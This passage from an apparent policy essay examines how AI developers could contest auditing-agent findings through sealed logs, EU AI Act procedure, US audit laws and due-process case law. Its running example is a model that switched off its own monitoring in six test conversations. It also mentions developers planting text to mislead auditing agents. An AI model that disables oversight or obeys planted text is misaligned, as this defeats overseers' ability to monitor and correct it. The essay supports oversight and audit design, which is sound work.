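The panels created two levels of protection. Business confidential information was available to people on an approved list. Only a smaller group could read highly sensitive business information, and only at secure sites, on computers with no outside connection. Nobody could send it by email, and the outside advisers who read it could not be employees of an aircraft maker. The published decisions leave out the protected figures.

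There appears to be no publicly known major leak of this information. The Airbus panel took almost five years to report, probably more because of the case's size than because of secrecy. A dispute about six transcripts should take much less time.

Both sides had a reason to follow the rules, since each had a manufacturer whose secrets the other could expose. In an AI treaty, states that audit each other would have a similar incentive. A state that audits others but has no advanced AI of its own would have less to lose from a leak.

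In an earlier aircraft case, Canada withheld financial information from a WTO panel because it considered the confidentiality rules too weak. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1999 that a panel may draw unfavorable conclusions from a state's refusal to show its evidence. An arbiter in an AI dispute would need the same power.

### An arbiter that two states would accept

In a WTO dispute, the two sides first try to agree on the panel's members. If they can't agree within 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. Citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve unless both sides agree. When the Airbus panel was due to begin in 2005, the Director-General was Pascal Lamy, who had recently been the EU's trade commissioner. One of his deputies appointed the members instead.

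A rule like this works only if no state can block appointments. The Appellate Body's members needed the approval of all WTO countries, and the United States refused to approve new members. By December 2019, the body had too few members to hear new appeals.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has a better safeguard in how its members are chosen. The two governments created it in 1981, after the hostage crisis. Each appoints three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an outside appointing authority chooses. If the governments don't name that authority, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration can. The tribunal has dealt with thousands of claims, even though the two countries have no diplomatic relations.

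Copying this arrangement exactly would be risky for AI audits, because the members appointed by each government might pass the other's secrets to their own. The two governments could instead let only the three neutral members read the six transcripts. They would also need a building and computers that neither side controlled. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre, checked by all the states involved, where computers could process secret data without revealing it. Such a site could also hold the reading room.

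It may be harder to find arbiters who understand the evidence. Both of the protective orders proposed in *Pickett* would have excluded anyone who developed competing software. A similar rule for AI would exclude many of the people who know how auditing agents fail. The two sides could agree on a list of 15 qualified people before the first audit and let each strike out five. At least

15 − 2 × 5 = 5

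would remain, and a random draw could select three. This prevents either side from vetoing everyone, though it can't guarantee that the best experts survive. They would also need to renew the list every year or two, because the field changes quickly and people change employers.

### What to decide about the six transcripts

The arbiter has four questions to answer.

1. Did the model actually switch off its monitoring, or did it only describe how to do so? The recorded tool calls should show whether it gave the command.
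2. Did the test cause the behaviour? Only a rerun can show this.
3. Does the safety requirement cover this situation? A rule for ordinary use might not apply when a tool returns an error that could never occur in practice.
4. Do enough failures remain to justify the finding? This depends on the pass mark that the overseer fixed before the audit.

Suppose the model gave the command in five of the conversations and only described it in the sixth. In one of the five, the agent had written the start of the model's reply, including part of the command. The arbiter might reject that transcript too, which would leave four valid failures. The finding of "requirement not met" would still be correct with a threshold of three failures, but not if the overseer had required five.

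An expert could test for cause by running one of the conversations 100 times with the faulty tool and 100 times with a corrected one. Suppose the model switches off its monitoring in 12 of the first 100 runs and in none of the others. If the fault made no difference, the chance of all 12 failures falling in the first group would be about one in 5,800. The arbiter could then be fairly sure that the fault had contributed.

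The developer might still lose, because real tools also fail and a model that switches off its monitoring whenever it receives a strange error could be dangerous. The arbiter would have to decide whether the requirement covers faulty tools as well as working ones, which is a question about the rule rather than the model.

### Experts and tools

A single expert probably can't answer all four questions. An engineer who has built test environments can check the simulated tools, while someone who knows the developer's monitoring system can say whether a command would really have switched it off. A statistician can design the repeated runs. The arbiter should still interpret the requirement, since technical experts have no special authority to decide how strict a rule should be.

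Reviewers would need the exact audited model, the recorded harness and the original simulated tools, all in a secure room. They must be able to change one part of a conversation, such as a tool's reply, and leave the rest as it was. They also need a program in the room that can search the log and show the full prompt behind each reply.

Each expert should write down a view of the six transcripts before discussing them with the others. The arbiter could then see where the experts disagreed and hear arguments on those points, instead of sitting through long testimony about everything, as the special master did in *Chun*.

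### An AI reader of the log

Nobody will want to read the whole log, so the experts will probably use an AI model to search it. Like the second agent that rechecks the transcripts, this model should come from a different company than the first agent, to avoid repeating the first agent's errors. It should also judge the conversations before it sees any of the first agent's notes or grades.

Any text that a developer planted to mislead the auditing agent could also mislead the AI reader. As a precaution, the AI reader can examine the transcripts twice, once with the developer's files and once without them. If its conclusions differ, a person should read the files to find out why.

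The experts can test the AI reader on control transcripts. If it classifies 50 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a reader with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting all 50 right. At an error rate of 6%, the chance of at least one mistake in the six disputed transcripts would be

1 − 0.94⁶ ≈ 31%.

An AI reader with this record would be good enough to find passages for the experts, who can check each one against the log, but not to decide the dispute.

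## What a developer can demand under present rules

No law now in force seems to give a developer the right to a sealed log. Its other rights depend on who ordered the audit. The European Union has the most detailed procedure, with deadlines and a right to see evidence, but nobody has yet settled whether that right covers the record of an AI agent's work. American rules deal more with who must hire an auditor than with how to contest the result. In a voluntary audit, the developer has only the rights in its contract.

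### The Commission's access to a model

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and fine their developers. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (PPC Land, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The regulation doesn't mention auditing agents, but the Commission or an expert it appoints could use one.

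Suppose the Commission is the overseer in the running example. Under Article 2, it must first adopt a decision specifying how and by when the developer has to give access. That access can cover the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's employees can reach. When the Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that developers had no way to contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final version doesn't give them one either. A developer could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but it would normally have to give access in the meantime and can be fined for refusing.

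Article 2(3) is the most important provision for a sealed log. It lets the Commission require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model. The Commission has good reason to want this, because the logs would show the developer its probes. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists records of evaluators' activity on a company's servers among the normal protections against leaks. If the Commission uses its power, the developer loses both that protection and its only independent record of the six conversations. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to keep a full log in its place.

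The power applies only "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer could therefore offer to encrypt its log as it is written and give the key to outside parties. The Commission would then find it harder to argue that the logging had to stop, because the developer couldn't read the probes. The draft would have let the Commission have logging measures disabled or removed, but the final version covers only disabling them.

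### Objecting to the expert

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Under Article 3, it must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer of such models, over at least the previous 12 months. If an expert's auditing agent runs on a rival's model, the expert probably pays that rival for access, and the audited developer could cite the contract as a reason to doubt the expert's independence.

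The developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to the expert, but these lead to the expert's dismissal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Even then, the Commission may keep the expert. Because the objections concern the expert's independence and qualifications, the developer can't use them to argue that a particular simulated tool is broken, which it wouldn't know at this stage anyway.

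### A ban before any access to the evidence

The Commission can investigate before it opens formal proceedings. Article 5(3) also lets it order interim measures at that stage, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. To order them, it needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning one that looks correct on first examination.

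The developer can't see the file until the Commission sends it preliminary findings, which come later. In the running example, the one-line result could keep the model off the market for weeks before anyone outside the Commission had read a transcript. The developer could ask the General Court to suspend the ban, but would have to do so without the evidence. The checks that disclose nothing would help most here. A secure environment could re-execute the six steps and pass them to a second agent within a day or two, which is fast enough even for an urgent case.

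### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

Article 7 gives the developer at least 21 days after receiving the preliminary findings to answer in writing. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. Under Article 13, it can extend the deadline if the developer asks before it passes and gives good reasons, but it must also consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

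Three weeks is short for this kind of dispute. The developer has to request the file, choose outside experts, wait for the Commission to set the terms of their access, and then have them rerun the tests. The regulation doesn't pause the deadline while the developer waits for access. A sensible developer would choose its experts before the findings arrive and request the file and an extension on the same day.

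The Annex limits the answer to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or

50 × 4,700 = 235,000 characters.

That is plenty of room to discuss six transcripts, which would fill about ten pages. The full log is 66 million characters long and would fill about 14,000 pages. Annexes that only supply evidence don't count towards the limit, but they must be "proportionate in number and length", so the developer would have to select evidence from the log.

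Article 14 creates two risks for a developer that files electronically. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so an answer sent on the evening of the deadline may be late. A document that contains "viruses, malware or other threats" counts as not received. In a dispute about a model's hacking abilities, the transcripts might include working attack code that sets off a virus scanner. The Commission must then tell the developer and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem.

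### Who may read the file

Article 8 gives the developer every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. It also lets a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read all the documents on the file without redactions, a form of closed review that American courts use under protective orders. The Commission can require these outsiders to read some or all of the file on its premises.

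These outside experts can't be employees of the developer when the Commission sets the terms. If an expert joins the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the expert and the developer must tell the Commission, and the expert must confirm that they no longer have the documents. The rule doesn't forbid the move, and a technical expert will remember a clever probe even without the documents.

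In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document from the outsiders if disclosure would harm whoever submitted it more than it would help the defence. It may also give them redacted documents instead of full ones to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden, and an investigation file with thousands of transcripts might well qualify as one. The outsiders have one week to ask for a version without the secrets if they think the developer's own engineers need to see a document. The Commission grants such requests only if access is indispensable to the defence.

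The Commission also decides these disputes itself. In EU competition cases, a hearing officer independent of the investigators rules on access to documents, but Regulation 2026/1755 doesn't provide for one. The only neutral arbiter is a court, which normally sees the evidence after the Commission has imposed the fine.

### Is the agent's log part of the file?

Under Article 8(5), the right of access doesn't cover confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission and several other bodies. Whether an auditing agent's log is an internal document is unsettled, and the answer may differ between parts of the log.

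| Part of the log | Reason to treat it as part of the file | Reason to treat it as internal |
|---|---|---|
| The six probes and replies | The finding rests on them | The probes reveal how the Commission tests models |
| Results from simulated tools | They show what the model was reacting to | The tools belong to the test method |
| Scores for all 6,000 probes | They supply the denominator | They resemble an official's working notes |
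| The agent's reasoning | It may mention that a tool was broken | It resembles an official's draft |

A developer's access to the log could also depend on who runs the agent. Article 8(5) covers the internal documents of the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on the AI Act, but doesn't mention the independent experts the Commission appoints for an evaluation. A log that an outside firm kept and sent to the Commission would therefore be harder to withhold than one the Commission's own staff produced. The Commission can also appoint panel members as its experts, and it isn't clear whether Article 8(5) would cover their logs.

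The Commission has an incentive to call the log internal. If the secrets are the Commission's own test methods, the exception for exceptional circumstances fits badly, because it protects the party that submitted a document. Article 8(5) would be the easier way to protect those methods.

The better argument is that at least the six transcripts belong to the file. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases treats internal documents as neither incriminating nor exculpatory, because the Commission can't rely on them as evidence. If the Commission fines a developer for what happened in six conversations, it can hardly call the transcripts internal. Under the same notice, companies can see the results and methodology of studies the Commission ordered for a case. An agent's investigation resembles such a study more than an official's memo. However, the notice doesn't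 govern cases under the AI Act, and a court might still allow the Commission to withhold the agent's reasoning.

Both sides would benefit from settling this before the audit. The Commission could state in its decision on access that the log will be part of the file and that only named outsiders may read it, in a secure room.

### A missing record in the *Intel* case

The closest precedents for incomplete or missing agent records are two competition cases in which Commission officials held meetings without keeping proper notes.

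In 2009 the Commission fined Intel more than €1 billion for giving computer makers rebates to keep them from buying a rival's chips. Its officials had interviewed a senior executive of Dell, Intel's largest customer, for over five hours but made only an internal note. The version of the note that Intel received during the investigation listed the topics but not what the executive had said about them.

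In its 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Commission must record every interview it conducts to collect information about the subject of an investigation, including "informal" ones, though it can choose the form. A list of topics didn't make up for the missing record. By this standard, a report stating only that an agent "tested the model's monitoring" would also be inadequate.

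But Intel lost on this point. The Commission hadn't used the interview against it, so Intel had to show that it had missed evidence in its favour and could have used that evidence in its defence. It had received Dell's written answers to the questions put to the executive, and it later saw a fuller version of the note in court. It never asked the court to call him as a witness. (Intel won its appeal on a different ground.)

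A developer would find this test hard to meet without a log. It would have to show that a record it has never seen contained something useful, and it couldn't call the auditing agent as a witness.

### Seven bad records in the *Qualcomm* case

Qualcomm had more success contesting the €997 million fine the Commission had imposed on it for paying Apple to buy chips only from Qualcomm. The General Court annulled the whole decision in June 2022, partly because the Commission hadn't properly recorded its meetings and calls with other companies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of dominance on the LTE chipsets market* (2022), the Commission has to record the "precise content" of such interviews.

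White & Case's *EU General Court quashes Qualcomm antitrust fine for "exclusivity payments"* describes seven inadequate records involving six outside parties. The Commission argued that these parties had probably said much the same in the meetings as in their written answers, but the court dismissed this as speculation. It also rejected the argument that Qualcomm should have asked it to hear witnesses. In *Intel*, other documents had shown roughly what the executive said, but the notes in Qualcomm's case had too little detail to show what was said.

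The court also looked at what the missing notes might have contained. Apple and Qualcomm's competitors might have said whether another company could have made the chips Apple needed, which turned out to be a weak point in the Commission's case. Chillin'Competition's *Case T-235/18, Qualcomm v European Commission (Part I)* (2022) considers this link between the missing notes and the theory of the case more important than the number of errors. A developer could draw a similar link if the record of the simulated tools was missing, since a faulty tool might explain all six failures.

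Qualcomm learned of one of the meetings only by asking an American court to order disclosure of evidence. A developer would have no comparable way to discover an audit session that the overseer hadn't reported.

The court also found an error that could easily occur in an audit. The Commission accused Qualcomm of abuse in two markets, and Qualcomm submitted an economic analysis covering both. The Commission then dropped one market without giving Qualcomm a chance to redo its analysis. In an audit, the preliminary findings might report six failures in 6,000 probes, and the developer might reply that its expert would expect six false flags from the grader. If the final decision counts only the 100 probes that gave the model a chance to switch off its monitoring, that reply is useless. Under the reasoning in *Qualcomm*, the Commission should let the developer respond to the new figure before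 deciding.

Neither judgment applies directly to AI audits. Both relied on a specific duty in competition law to record interviews. Regulation 2026/1755 contains no such duty, and a probe of a model isn't an interview with a person. A developer can make more use of the broader principle in *Qualcomm*, where the General Court held that the Commission can't get around a company's right to see the file by relying on incriminating information that it received orally and never wrote down. An agent's unrecorded observation would raise the same problem.

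Timing adds to the uncertainty, because the Commission will usually evaluate a model before it opens proceedings. In *Qualcomm*, the General Court accepted earlier case law under which the duty to record interviews began only once proceedings were open. The Court of Justice later applied the duty to interviews held before that point as well, in *Casino* (2023).

### Closed cases and old logs

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case, but Article 6 lets it reopen the case if its decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. That would cover a developer that passed its audit by planting text for the agent to read, though the Commission would probably need the log to prove it.

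Under Article 10, the Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation, such as another request for information, restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years. Time spent in court doesn't count. The Commission may therefore still be able to impose a fine after five years, so the key holders should plan to keep the log of a European audit for at least ten.

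### Audit laws in the United States

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, which applies to the most advanced models. From 1 January 2028, large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must have access to the materials it reasonably needs and can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, but no procedure for contesting them.

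Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can negotiate such a procedure in the contract. This gives it a stronger position than it would have against a regulator, but the same arrangement may lead auditors to avoid findings that could lose them next year's work.

Whether a failure counts as a safety incident under the bill can depend on what the test was designed to do. The version on the Illinois General Assembly's website includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The six failures wouldn't count if the agent had set out to make the model switch off its monitoring, but they might if the model did so deceptively while the agent was testing something else. The finding alone wouldn't show which had happened, but the prompts in the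 log probably would.

Two bills introduced in California in 2025 dealt with oversight of auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A misconduct complaint might help a developer whose auditor had hidden a conflict of interest, but it would be less useful when an honest auditor's agent had made a mistake.

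The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can't enforce its terms in court against either the auditor or the government.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

If a dispute reaches an American federal court, the overseer has to persuade the judge to admit the agent's finding as evidence. When an expert witness presents a technical conclusion, Rule 702 requires the court to check that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. An overseer might try to avoid this check by submitting the machine's output without an expert.

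Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same tests to the output itself, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary invited public comments until February 2026. The Supreme Court must approve new rules, and Congress then has time to block them, so this one couldn't take effect before December 2027.

Under such a rule, a one-line finding would have little chance of being admitted on its own. The overseer would need to show what the agent examined, how often its grader makes mistakes and whether the test worked properly in this case. A sealed log could supply much of this evidence. But the rule would apply only in federal court, and a regulator could still act on the finding before any trial.

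### Contracts for voluntary audits

Most outside audits of advanced AI are still voluntary, and developers negotiate a separate confidential contract for each. Sometimes even the evaluator's name is secret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These contracts often let the developer read a report before publication and ask for confidential passages to be removed. The developer can then point out mistakes, but it could also claim secrecy to remove an embarrassing passage.

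One safeguard lets the evaluator comment on the redactions. METR has read the passages of Anthropic's risk reports that were blacked out for the public, so it can judge whether they would change a reader's view. The six METR researchers now working inside Anthropic have a similar right to object publicly. Both arrangements help outsiders trust what the developer has published, but neither helps a developer that thinks the evaluator is wrong.

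Embedded evaluators can settle some disagreements informally, because they can ask an engineer whether a strange error could occur in the real system. Most evaluators have less time than embedded ones. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. More time would let evaluators rerun their tests and catch false alarms, so a developer that allows only a few days is partly responsible if a finding is unreliable.

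Some organisations are trying to standardise these contracts. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements for pre-release testing, and the AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard, AEF-1. AEF-1 covers issues such as sufficient technical access, conflicts of interest and payment that doesn't depend on the result.

### Disagreements in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller procedure for disputes. At fixed points in the audit, the developer could correct factual errors in the draft, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document its responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see how it handled the objections. If the two sides still disagreed, the dispute would go through a series of steps that might end in arbitration, without seriously delaying the rest of the audit. Arbitration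 could also settle disputes about redactions, unless a standards body existed to do so.

The proposal lets an auditor draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason. It also requires the auditor to document its methods, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to check the result. If an AI agent did the audit, the other auditor would need the agent's log to do this.

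However, under the proposal developers would also promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test questions and the model's answers without the auditor's consent. That protects the tests, but it makes the right to correct errors much less useful in the running example. The developer could correct a wrong date or a misunderstanding about its safety policy, but the evidence it most needed to challenge would be in the six transcripts it had promised not to read. Letting an arbiter read those transcripts would allow them to be checked without breaking the promise.

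Auditors also have reasons to want a log. Brundage and colleagues worry that a developer might sue over an honest finding that damaged its reputation or share price, and that small audit firms would therefore avoid the riskiest models. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow accepted good practice. An auditor would have to prove, possibly years later, that it had followed it, and a sealed log that it couldn't have edited would be better evidence than its memory.

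## What due process the sealed log preserves

Due process is the American term for the fair procedure that a government owes people before it takes away their liberty or property. British and European courts apply similar rules under the right to a fair hearing. The accused party must get notice of the case against it, access to the evidence and a chance to answer. A neutral person must decide and give reasons, and the loser needs a way to appeal. These parts depend on one another. A developer that doesn't know about the six transcripts can't answer them, and an appeal court can do little to review a decision given without reasons.

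These duties bind only governments, but a contract for a voluntary audit can copy them.

### How much procedure is enough

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits in 1972 after officials decided that he had recovered, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

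As a rough calculation, an extra safeguard is worth adding if

reduction in the risk of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a false finding costs a developer $50 million, and opening the log cuts the chance of a false finding from 10% to 4%. Opening the log then saves an expected $3 million per contested finding (0.06 × $50 million), far more than a few weeks of an arbiter's and experts' time would cost. These figures are illustrative, and judges don't apply the test as arithmetic. They would also count any harm a dangerous model did while the arbiter deliberated.

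Eldridge lost because the Court thought a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* notes that a claimant who won the later hearing received full back payments. Before the payments stopped, a claimant's representative could also read everything the officials had relied on. *Mathews* is therefore weak support for making a developer wait for a hearing, since a developer with a one-line finding cannot see the evidence behind it or recover the weeks it loses on a product launch.

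The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often officials were wrong. Of the decisions that claimants appealed to a hearing, 58.6% were reversed, but those reversals made up only 3.3% of all decisions. Anyone who estimates an auditing agent's error rate from contested findings will also have to choose whether to divide the number overturned by the number contested or by the total number of findings.

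### Evidence owed to a company

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) shows what process an American court will require when a company faces a national security decision. CFIUS is the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. In 2012 Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had to tell Ralls what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

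Ralls had already met officials, given them a presentation and answered their questions. The court didn't think this was enough, because Ralls could not tailor its arguments to concerns it had never heard. A developer would have the same problem if a regulator invited it to comment on the words "requirement not met". The judges doubted that more evidence would have changed the President's decision, but ordered the disclosure anyway.

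Afterwards, the government gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review*. Officials had evidently withheld much more than they needed to.

*Ralls* does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. Most of a civilian regulator's probes would be confidential but unclassified, so the regulator couldn't rely on that exemption for them. A security agency that tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons might well classify its probes, and the developer would then have no right under *Ralls* to see them.

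### The gist

British courts have set a minimum of disclosure that applies even to the most sensitive evidence. From 2005 to 2011, ministers could impose control orders on people they suspected of terrorism, restricting where they went and whom they met. Three men challenged their orders because the case against them rested largely on material that only the judge and the special advocates could read. In 2009, all nine judges in the House of Lords ruled for the men in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, usually called *AF (No 3)*.

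Lord Phillips said that a suspect must receive enough information about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. The government can keep the details and sources of the evidence secret. But if the open case consists only of general assertions, and the court relies solely or decisively on secret material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

One example in the judgment was an allegation that a man had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer with an alibi without knowing who had reported him. By contrast, "requirement not met" is a general assertion. A gist that passed the test might read: "In six of 6,000 test conversations, the model gave a command that stopped the program that was recording its actions. Each time, it had just received an error from a simulated file editor." The developer's engineers could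 then check whether that command would stop the real program, and which errors the real editor produces.

The secure environment could release this information on a fixed form along with the finding. The number of failures takes 13 bits, since it can be anything from 0 to 6,000. With 16 possible kinds of command and 16 kinds of preceding event, those two fields take 4 bits each. Two yes-or-no fields could show whether the tool was simulated and whether the agent wrote the opening words of the reply. The total is

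13 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 23 bits,

less than a third of what Rowstron's 40 one-word answers can carry.

Lord Phillips considered why a suspect should get a gist of the secret evidence even when it is overwhelming. He accepted that judges could sometimes be sure disclosure would make no difference, partly because ministers needed only reasonable suspicion. But he didn't want to depend on judges to tell an overwhelming case from a misunderstanding the suspect could have cleared up. He also thought people resent a decision they had no chance to influence, and that the public needs to see justice done.

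If the government won't reveal enough of its evidence, a British court can't force it to, but can stop it from relying on that evidence. An arbiter could give the overseer the same choice for each transcript, either to reveal enough of it or to stop relying on it.

### Proof behind the gist

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, received a gist of the reasons for his sanctions and still had to contest them for years. The EU froze his assets in 2001 because he was on a United Nations list of people with alleged links to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze because nobody had told him the reasons. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains that the court left the freeze in effect for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. Kadi then received a summary of the reasons, and the EU listed him again.

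Kadi won a second time in 2013, in the case known as *Kadi II*. *Commission v. Kadi*, an article on the judgment, reports that most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer. But the authorities produced no evidence to support them once he disputed them. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the Commission had no evidence to produce because it had received only the UN's summary.

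Like the Commission, an overseer with a finding but no log could describe its accusation clearly and still lose in court. The log therefore protects correct findings as well as innocent developers.

The Court of Justice also held that one well-supported reason can justify a decision if it is serious enough on its own. For a model that must never switch off its monitoring, one genuine transcript would therefore be enough, even if the arbiter rejected the other five. The General Court, the lower court in the same case, had ruled that secrecy can't stop judges from examining the evidence. According to Diritti Comparati, the General Court called the narrower review the Commission wanted a "simulacrum" of judicial protection.

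### The Houston teachers and the secret score

In 2011 the Houston school district began to rate teachers with a program that neither they nor the district could inspect. The Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), owned by the software company SAS, compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the average progress across Texas. SAS then based each teacher's rating on the ratio

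teacher's index = EVAAS score / standard error,

where the standard error measures the statistical uncertainty in the score. An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. In 2012 the district set itself a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over three school years, 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them left.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the school district didn't verify the scores it received. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher.

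Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district to change one teacher's data, and this might change everyone else's scores. Judge Stephen Smith pointed out that a teacher would therefore need the data behind all the scores to verify one. A sealed log is easier to correct, because an arbiter can reject one transcript and recount the rest.

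Texas law gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, a representative and the right to question witnesses, but Smith thought these rights meant little if nobody at the hearing could test the score. He relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked and could question its director, but the appeals court held that they also needed a chance to test the samples themselves.

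The district argued that the Constitution didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that the district then had to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. An index of −2.01 led to a different rating than one of −1.99, so he also rejected the argument that teachers didn't need to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. He didn't believe that hearing officers could freely ignore the scores while the district was pressing to remove low scorers.

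In May 2017 Smith allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go to trial. He dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The case never reached trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled that October and agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees. The district had dropped EVAAS in 2016. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, it also agreed to limit its use of similar scores and to consult a panel that included teachers.

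Unlike the controllers in *Banks*, a developer still has its sample, the model, but it doesn't know which conversations to try. The controllers at least knew which drug to test for. If the developer's own tests trigger the fault only once in 100,000 conversations, a run of 6,000 has a 94% chance of missing it (0.99999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94). The developer needs the six prompts, or someone it trusts to run them.

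Smith also cited an older rule that a tribunal hearing a teacher's case should have some academic expertise and appear impartial. An arbiter without technical help would appear impartial but lack the relevant expertise.

### Two proposals from legal scholars

Danielle Citron, a law professor, proposed something close to an investigation log in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She described how programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into a Colorado benefits system. People lost benefits under rules that no legislature or agency had adopted, and officials often couldn't explain why. Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer, since people tend to trust computers too much.

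An auditing agent's log can supply the facts, but the agent doesn't apply a list of written rules as a benefits program does. The pass mark and grading instructions the overseer fixed beforehand would take the place of those rules, and the arbiter would have to write the reasons.

Citron also saw a problem with applying *Mathews* to one case at a time. An expert's examination of a program may cost more than one person's benefits are worth, but a correction helps everyone the program would have treated wrongly. Similarly, if the overseer used the same faulty simulated tool in audits of ten developers, opening one sealed log could lead to corrections in all ten, provided that the arbiter orders the overseer to recheck the other nine.

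In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that individuals should have a right, modelled on due process, to challenge important decisions made by AI. They compare existing ways of contesting decisions by how detailed the procedure is and whether the law also specifies the right outcome. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but says little about how. American credit card law is much more precise. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles.

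A clause saying only that the developer "may contest the finding" would resemble the European rule, and the overseer could delay the review or choose the reviewer. A useful clause names the arbiter, the deadlines, the people who will release their key shares, and the number of valid failures needed to uphold the finding.

### Four designs

The table applies the six parts to four designs. None of them yet includes a gist.

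| Part of due process | Finding only | Log with the developer's key | Log read by the arbiter alone | Log read by the arbiter and the developer's outside counsel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the case | The name of the requirement | Full | The name of the requirement | Full for counsel, but not for the developer |
| Access to the evidence | None | Full | None | Full for counsel and their experts |
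| Chance to answer | A bare denial | A full answer, if anyone agrees to hear it | A bare denial and some guesses | A full answer from counsel, with limited help from the developer |
| Neutral decider | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons | None | The agent's explanation | The arbiter's, partly secret | The arbiter's, in full for counsel |
| Appeal | Possible, but with no record to review | Possible, if the developer releases the log | Possible, but the developer can't identify the mistakes | Possible, with counsel identifying the mistakes |

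Giving the developer the key meets the access requirements of *Ralls* and *AF (No 3)* better than the other designs do. An honest developer might prefer this to review by an arbiter alone. But it exposes all the overseer's probes and lets a guilty developer keep the log sealed.

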